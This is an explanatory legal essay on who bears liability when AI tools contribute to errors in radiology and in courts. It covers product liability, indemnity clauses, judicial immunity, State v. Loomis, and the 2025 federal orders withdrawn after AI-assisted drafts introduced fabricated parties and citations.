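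The doctrine does not normally defeat a claim that the tool's design was defective. FDA clearance usually does not block claims under state law either. In 2008, the US Supreme Court gave makers broad protection for devices that pass the FDA's full premarket approval, but most radiology AI goes through an easier process. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Aldhafeeri, 2025) reviewed 38 articles and described liability as unresolved when radiologists rely on a cleared tool that misses an abnormality.

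### Rodgers v. Christie

A patient in the United States who sues the maker of an AI tool may first have to persuade a court that software is a product. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool used in New Jersey, after her son was murdered, allegedly by a man whom a state court had released days earlier. She sued under the state's product liability act, which does not define "product", and failed to persuade the court that the tool was one.

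A federal trial judge dismissed the case in 2019. He ruled that the assessment was not a product and that it "merely informs" a judge's decision, according to *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), an account by Arnold Ventures, the foundation's own organization.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the assessment was not a product. Judge Krause (2020), in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, used the definition in the Restatement, which covers tangible goods sold commercially and other things sufficiently like them. She gave two reasons:

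1. Nobody distributed the assessment commercially. Rodgers had not challenged this finding on appeal, so she had lost the right to dispute it.
2. The assessment was a formula, which is neither tangible nor much like something tangible. Information, guidance and recommendations are not products, and strict liability for distributing ideas would raise concerns about free speech.

Rodgers replied that the assessment made the release system unsafe. Krause answered that the act covers defective products, not everything that causes harm or fails to achieve its purpose. The trial judge had also found that Rodgers had not plausibly alleged that the assessment caused the death. The appeals court did not review that finding, so it left open whether a judge's decision breaks the chain of causation.

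The ruling is weak authority for the maker of a head-scan tool. The opinion is not binding precedent, even in the same court, and its first reason does not apply to a tool that a company sells to hospitals. The second reason is more likely to apply, because a flag is arguably a recommendation. But a clerk can add up the Public Safety Assessment by hand, while a head-scan tool is software that has to be run, and the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

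Later decisions about other software have been more favorable to claimants. In 2023, a federal judge in California handling lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media examined the apps feature by feature instead of deciding whether a whole app was a product. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over a chatbot after her son's suicide, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas expressed in it. Both were early rulings by trial judges, and neither case involved a professional between the software and the person harmed.

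On this approach, a patient would do better to challenge how the tool processes scans than what it concludes. He could argue, for instance, that it discarded the image slices that showed the blood. The maker would answer that he was really complaining about a wrong opinion.

### Who pays after the patient is paid

The contract between the supplier and the hospital can again change who bears the loss. An indemnity clause requires one party to cover the other's losses from certain claims. A hold-harmless clause does much the same, and often also stops one party from claiming against the other. Other clauses cap what the supplier owes, sometimes at a year's fees.

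Suppose a patient wins $1,000,000 and can collect all of it from either the hospital or the maker. Without a contract, the hospital would ultimately bear 70% and the maker 30%.

| Contract | Patient collects from the hospital | Patient collects from the maker |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | Hospital $700,000, maker $300,000 | Hospital $700,000, maker $300,000 |
| Maker owes the hospital at most $100,000 | Hospital $900,000, maker $100,000 | Hospital $700,000, maker $300,000 |
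| Hospital indemnifies the maker | Hospital $1,000,000 | Hospital $1,000,000 |
| Maker indemnifies the hospital | Maker $1,000,000 | Maker $1,000,000 |

The cap helps the maker only if the patient collects from the hospital, since it limits what the hospital can claim back. Under an indemnity, the hospital bears the loss whichever of the two the patient collects from, provided both can pay. If the hospital is bankrupt, its promise is worth little and the maker bears the loss. Courts may also refuse to enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence unless the wording is clear.

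Hospitals' contracts with suppliers are usually confidential, so there is little public evidence of their terms. In a 2009 commentary in the medical journal JAMA, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described hold-harmless clauses in contracts for health records software. Under these clauses, suppliers avoided liability even when their software contributed to an injury, on the theory that clinicians were learned intermediaries who should catch its errors. The commentary shows that such terms existed, but not how common they are in contracts for AI tools today.

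A hospital that signs such a clause takes on the cost of errors it may be unable to detect. It could instead ask the supplier to cover losses from misses above an agreed rate, but both would then have to count the misses. The Product Liability Directive does not restrict most of these agreements, as long as they do not change the patient's rights. It also lets an imaging company agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from a small software firm whose component it uses.

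### One missed bleed under both systems

Suppose a hospital uses a tool that first went on sale in 2027. The tool does not flag the man's bleed, and two remote radiologists both report that there is none. He goes home and is left disabled, with losses of 1,000,000 in local currency. The table compares Germany with an American state whose courts have not decided whether software is a product.

| Question | Germany | American state |
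|---|---|---|
| Is the tool a product? | Yes | Open to argument |
| Must the man prove carelessness by the maker? | No | Not formally, but a design claim may come close |
| Who helps him get the test data? | The court, once his claim is plausible | The court, through ordinary pretrial discovery |
| Can the court presume a defect? | Yes, in set situations | Usually not, though he can rely on circumstantial evidence |
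| Do the radiologists' mistakes reduce what the maker owes him? | No | Yes, where each party owes only its own share |
| Does a warning to the radiologists protect the maker? | Not by itself | It may defeat a claim about warnings |

If both radiologists were careless and the tool was defective, German law would let the man collect the full 1,000,000 from the maker. In an American state with several-only liability, he could collect only 300,000 from the maker if the jury put 30% of the fault on it. He would have to collect the rest from the radiologists, their company or the hospital.

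If both radiologists read the scan carefully, a product claim may be the man's only way to get compensation. But the thinner the layer of blood, the easier it is to excuse the radiologists, and the easier it is for the maker to say that nobody could expect its tool to find it. The man would need to show that the tool should have detected what careful people could not, perhaps because the maker had advertised it as a way to catch the bleeds that radiologists miss.

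## Who answers for an AI-assisted court decision

A patient harmed by a careless radiologist can sue the radiologist, the hospital and perhaps the maker of the tool, but if a judge carelessly sends a defendant to jail, the defendant usually cannot get money from the judge or the officials who advised the judge. Courts deal with mistakes mainly by changing the decision, through a corrected order, an appeal or a new judge. Occasionally, they discipline someone.

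Several doctors in a hospital can share a diagnosis, but in court the law gives the power to jail someone to a judge. The judge may take advice but must decide personally. In Morgan v. United States (1936), a case about livestock market fees set by a cabinet secretary, the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could sift and analyze the evidence, but the secretary had to consider it himself. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that nobody should have questioned the secretary about how he reached his decision, just as nobody could question a judge that way. The parties therefore have almost no way to learn whether a judge read the file or just followed an AI's score.

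### Judicial immunity

Judges cannot be sued for damages over their judicial acts, even if they acted carelessly or dishonestly. In Stump v. Sparkman (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to sterilize her 15-year-old daughter. He held no hearing, the girl had no lawyer, and she believed doctors were removing her appendix. The Supreme Court held that she could not sue him, because ruling on a petition is a judicial act and no law clearly placed this petition outside his court's power.

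Absolute judicial immunity does not cover acts in the complete absence of jurisdiction or acts that are not judicial. In Forrester v. White (1988), a judge who had fired a probation officer was acting as an employer and had no absolute immunity. A judge who jails someone after reading only a risk score is still performing a judicial act. A chief judge who chooses the risk-score tool for a whole county looks more like an administrator and might have less protection.

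The usual defense of judicial immunity is that every case has a loser, and judges who feared lawsuits would protect themselves instead of deciding fairly. In bail cases, judges already have an incentive to err toward detention, which lawsuits by jailed defendants might offset. But victims of released defendants would presumably sue too, as June Rodgers sued the foundation behind New Jersey's pretrial tool. Their claims would often be larger, so abolishing immunity might make judges stricter.

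### Clerks and pretrial officers

Courts extend judicial immunity to people other than judges based on the task they were doing, not their job title. Law clerks generally share the judge's immunity when they help decide a case. The Supreme Court held in Antoine v. Byers & Anderson (1993) that court reporters do not, because making a transcript involves no judgment about the case. The reporter in that case had failed for years to produce a transcript that a convicted man needed for his appeal. A clerk who researches an order is therefore well protected, but a clerk who puts the wrong file on the court's docket may have less protection, since that task requires no discretion.

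Several federal appeals courts give pretrial and probation officers absolute immunity for reports they prepare for a judge. Officers often have only qualified immunity for work closer to policing, such as having someone arrested for breaking release conditions. Qualified immunity protects them unless they violated a right that was already clearly established in law.

The pretrial officer who entered two missed court dates for the man arrested for burglary would probably have absolute immunity, and the supervisor who let the recommendation stand might too. Even without immunity, the man would have a weak case under section 1983, the main federal law for suing state and local officials over constitutional rights. The Supreme Court held in Daniels v. Williams (1986) that carelessness alone does not violate the constitutional right to due process. In Baker v. McCollan (1979), a Texas sheriff's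 office held a man for several days because his brother had used his name. The Court held that he had no constitutional claim because officers had arrested him on a valid warrant and the detention was short. An officer who knowingly invented a missed court date would be in a much worse position than one who copied it from a database.

### When a European state pays for a court's mistake

European Union law sometimes makes the state pay for a court's mistake. In Köbler (C-224/01), decided in 2003, an Austrian professor claimed a long-service increment that Austria gave only for years at Austrian universities. Austria's highest administrative court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance, then withdrew its question and rejected his claim. The Court of Justice held that a state must compensate someone for a ruling by a court of last instance on three conditions:

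1. The court broke a rule of EU law that gives rights to individuals.
2. The breach was sufficiently serious, which for a court means that it manifestly disregarded the law.
3. The breach directly caused the damage.

Whether a breach is manifest depends partly on how clear the rule was, whether the court's mistake was excusable and whether the court failed to refer a required question to the Court of Justice. The Austrian court had misread the law, but not manifestly, so Köbler received nothing. In Traghetti del Mediterraneo (2006), the Court of Justice added that a state cannot exclude liability just because the mistake lay in interpreting the law or assessing the evidence.

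If a supreme court relied on an EU judgment that an AI tool had made up, the state would have trouble arguing that the error was excusable, since anyone could have checked whether the judgment existed. But Köbler is of little use to a defendant in a bail case, because it covers only breaches of EU law by courts of last instance. A first hearing takes place in a lower court, and the mistake usually concerns national law or the facts.

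### What a judge may do with a risk score

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is State v. Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A tool called COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

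Loomis argued that he could not challenge his score because the tool's maker kept the weight of each factor secret, that the tool scored him by what groups of similar people had done, and that it used his sex as a factor. The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had been able to check the answers that went into the score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

The court did limit the use of scores. Judges may consider one when deciding whether a low-risk offender could avoid prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. Reports containing a COMPAS score must also warn judges that:

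- the maker keeps its method secret
- the score describes groups, not an individual
- nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's own population
- some studies suggest that it rates minority offenders as high risk too often
- the tool needs regular monitoring and adjustment as populations change

The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because a judge who concludes that someone cannot be supervised safely in the community will usually send that person to prison. The requirement of independent reasons is also easy to meet formally, since a judge can nearly always cite the seriousness of the offense and nobody can ask whether that decided the case.

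If a bail judge in the burglary case followed the rule from Loomis, which was about sentencing, she would have to give a reason besides the score. Her obvious reason would be that the man had missed court twice. But that reason comes from the same faulty entry that raised his score, so it would not be independent of the score.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. That year, in State v. Walls, the Kansas Court of Appeals gave defendants more protection than Wisconsin had. A judge had used a risk assessment to set a man's probation conditions but let him see only a summary. The appeals court held that he was entitled to the whole document. In State v. Gordon (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court refused to consider a due process challenge to a risk tool because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing.

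Of these rulings, Walls would have helped the man arrested for burglary the most. He needed to see the two missed court dates listed on the form while his lawyer could still tell the judge where he had been on the second date. He did not need to know how the tool weighed them.

### Two faulty orders

Generative AI can supply the reasons for a decision as well as the recommendation, which raises a different problem. The ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that on the same day in July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings with serious errors. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public education. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. Both judges later explained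 the errors in letters to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which supports the federal judiciary.

| | Wingate | Neals |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law clerk | A law school intern |
| Tool | Perplexity | ChatGPT |
| Use | Drafting from public information on the docket | Legal research |
| What went wrong with review | An early draft reached the docket without the usual review | A draft went out before a citation check |
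| Who reported the errors | Lawyers for the state | Lawyers for CorMedix |
| New rules | Independent review by a second clerk, printouts of all cited cases | Written ban on AI for clerks and interns drafting rulings, several levels of review |

Neals wrote that the intern had used ChatGPT without permission and without telling anyone. He had already banned AI for this work in his chambers, but only orally. A written ban is easier to prove, but it would not have exposed an intern who ignored it. A citation check would have caught most of the errors even if no one knew about ChatGPT.

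Wingate (2025) attributed his errors to "a lapse in human oversight", meaning that someone had posted an early draft instead of the final version. He wrote that it was his job to ensure the accuracy of the cases he cites, and that he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct. He did not explain whether he had read the order before it appeared, and his own share of the blame depends most on that detail. A judge whose staff posted a different draft from the one he approved has a better excuse than a judge who approved the faulty draft without reading it.

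The order contained obvious errors. According to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026), it named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two defendants nobody had sued. It also quoted phrases that do not appear in the law, claimed without evidence that three universities had already canceled programs, and cited declarations by four people who may not exist. The state's lawyers objected two days later, and a corrected version replaced the order the next day.

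The withdrawal made the errors harder to trace. Wingate removed the original order from public view and declined to restore it, although the state wanted a complete record for an appeal. The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he described the mistakes as clerical and cited a federal rule that lets judges correct oversights. In his letter, he defended the removal by saying that people without lawyers might otherwise cite the faulty order. Marking the order as replaced by a later one would have met that concern and kept the history visible.

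The parties got no explanation of how the errors had happened. Wingate gave one only after Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked him in October whether AI had played a part, which is help most litigants can't expect.

The new rules in Wingate's chambers would stop only some of these errors. Clerks cannot print a case that does not exist, so the printouts should expose an invented citation even if both clerks are tired. To catch an invented plaintiff or a false quotation from the statute, the second clerk would also have to compare the draft with the complaint, the declarations and the law itself. If the second clerk instead skimmed a draft that the first had already checked, the review could add as little as a second person did in the experiments on shared monitoring.

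The corrected order gives reason to doubt that a second review is enough. It still cited a 1974 appeals court ruling, Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk, that Mississippi Today could not find. The newspaper raised the problem in July 2025, but the citation remained. On August 19, Wingate issued a longer-lasting preliminary injunction that incorporated the corrected order by reference, including its citation to the nonexistent case.

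### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

The state appealed. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, told lawyers to be ready to discuss whether to reassign the case, "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court", according to MyJoyOnline. *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one judge asked at the hearing how the panel could be sure that made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

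On October 22, in Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch (No. 25-60496), the panel vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion makes two criticisms that are easy to confuse.

Smith first criticized the false material. He called the proceedings "a botch job", listed the invented parties and quotations, and noted that the corrected order still contained the Cousins citation. He also objected that Wingate had removed the false statements without explaining why he had included them or why the order still stood without them. Smith wrote that the panel was lucky to have seen the original order, which it could do because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

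The second criticism is about the legal analysis, and would apply equally to an order written without AI. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court set out two steps for a free speech challenge to a whole law. The judge first works out everything the law covers, then asks whether its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. According to Stieber's *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (2026), Wingate treated this as a formality. He relied on the plaintiffs' belief that certain books and programs were at risk. Smith wrote that Wingate had accepted the plaintiffs' claims with "barely a glance at the arguments of the defendants" (quoted in the National Law Review's *Legal Analysis So Poor That It Hardly Deserves the Label*, 2026).

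Smith connected the two in one sentence, blaming the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" for manipulating the law to suit a policy agenda. The remark seems more a jibe than a finding. The opinion relies on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose, and he had admitted only that a clerk used Perplexity on an early draft of the first order. He had not said that AI produced the injunction's legal reasoning.

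The legal errors alone would probably have been enough to vacate the injunction. The false material mattered more to the reassignment, which the Fifth Circuit seldom orders. One of its two tests considers these factors:

1. whether the judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside earlier views or findings that proved wrong
2. whether a new judge would preserve the appearance of justice
3. whether the duplicated work would outweigh that benefit

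On the first test, Smith reasoned that a judge embarrassed by AI errors might be tempted to show that he had been right all along. The panel found that the case also met the second test, which is whether an observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality.

Two of the three judges endorsed this reasoning. The third, Judge Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The panel did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction on Wingate.

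A lawyer might have fared worse. In an opinion that February, Elrod (2026), the Fifth Circuit's chief judge, described how the court had ordered a lawyer to explain why it should not impose sanctions for unsupported quotations and citations in a brief. Smith sat on that panel too. Anyone may file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge with the circuit, but the chief judge must dismiss complaints that only attack the merits of a ruling. Penalties include a reprimand or a temporary halt to new cases, but only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment.

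Correcting a decision can also harm people who did nothing wrong. The teachers, students and parents who had won the injunction lost it, and they have to start again before another judge. Their lawyer told the Associated Press that the law would take effect seven days after the deadline for seeking a rehearing or after a refusal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

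### Guidance for judges

The Administrative Office issued interim guidance on AI on July 31, 2025, eight days after the two rulings were withdrawn. The guidance allows courts to use and experiment with AI, and recommends considering "whether the use of AI should be disclosed", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Senior judges or courts in several other countries had already issued their own rules, which differ most on disclosure.

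| Guidance | Disclosure | Delegation | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, 2025 | Consider it | Do not delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases | Verify all AI output independently |
| England and Wales, 2025 | Judges generally need not describe their preparatory work | Judges remain personally responsible for what they issue | Check accuracy before relying on it; AI not recommended for legal research |
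| Federal Court of Canada, 2023 | Consult the public before using AI to make judgments | No automated decision-making without that consultation | Judges and clerks must verify AI output |
| Colombia's Constitutional Court, 2024 | State that AI was used, and for what | AI may not replace the judge's own reasoning | Verify the output |

Colombia's rules came from a 2023 case in which a judge in Cartagena had to decide whether an insurer could charge an autistic boy's family fees for his therapy. The judge asked ChatGPT about the law and included its answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because he had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT, but it required more openness and checking in future.

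The English approach assumes that if a judge has checked everything and takes responsibility for it, the tool matters no more to the parties than a textbook would. The Colombian approach gives the parties a reason to check particular passages more closely. This is useful when the judge's checking fails, which is when the parties most need help. But they would soon learn very little from a routine notice on every ruling.

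Neither approach works if the judge does not know that anyone used AI. Neals could not have disclosed his intern's use of AI because the intern had concealed it from him. Under the English guidance, judges should discuss AI with any staff who use it for them. A court could go further and have clerks note on each draft which tool they used and what they checked. That note would be at least as useful to the judge as a public statement.

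This guidance mostly covers chatbots and other software that writes text. It may not apply to a pretrial officer who uses a points-based risk tool, and Loomis may not either, because that ruling concerned sentencing. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for high-risk court systems will cover some of these uses from December 2027.

### What the man held for nine days can obtain

The man arrested for burglary wants his freedom, a correct record and some compensation for the job he lost. In the United States, he would have to seek these from different people.

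| From whom | What he can obtain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | A new hearing if fresh information appears | He has to find the jail record from inside a jail |
| Second judge or a higher court | Release, or easier conditions | It took nine days |
| Agency that runs the database | A corrected record | He may not know which agency made the error |
| Pretrial officer and supervisor | Probably nothing | Immunity, and carelessness is not a constitutional violation |
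| County | Damages, if its own policy caused a constitutional violation | One faulty entry does not prove a policy |
| State | Perhaps something under its own compensation or claims laws | Many such laws exclude judicial decisions or cover only wrongful convictions |
| Maker of the tool | Probably nothing | Rodgers v. Christie, and the tool added up the points correctly |
| His first lawyer | Damages for malpractice | He must show that a competent lawyer would have found the jail record and won his release |
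| Judicial conduct commission | Discipline of the judge | An honest mistake is not misconduct, and he would receive no money |

The county is the most promising defendant if the same thing has happened before. If officials knew that the state database omitted jail stays and still told officers to enter every missed court date without asking why, the man could argue that this was a policy of ignoring a known risk of jailing people by mistake. He would still have to show that nine days in jail under a judge's order violated the Constitution, which Baker v. McCollan would make difficult. If the pretrial agency belongs to the state instead of the county, he cannot seek damages from the agency under section 1983.

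He would have somewhat better prospects in Europe. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to compensation for unlawful detention, including detention ordered by a judge. But a mistaken order is not always unlawful. In Benham v. United Kingdom (1996), magistrates had jailed a man for not paying a local tax, and a higher court held that they were wrong. The European Court of Human Rights decided that he had no right to compensation, because the magistrates had acted within their powers. A judge who relied in good faith on a faulty database might be in the same position.

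In Germany, the state generally compensates defendants for time in pretrial detention if prosecutors drop the charges or a court acquits them, even if nobody made a mistake. At the rate set in 2020, €75 a day, the man would receive €675 for nine days and could also claim lost earnings. He would not have to prove whether the officer, the supervisor, the database or the judge was at fault. But if a court convicted him of the burglary, he would normally receive nothing, even though the entry about the missed court date was wrong.
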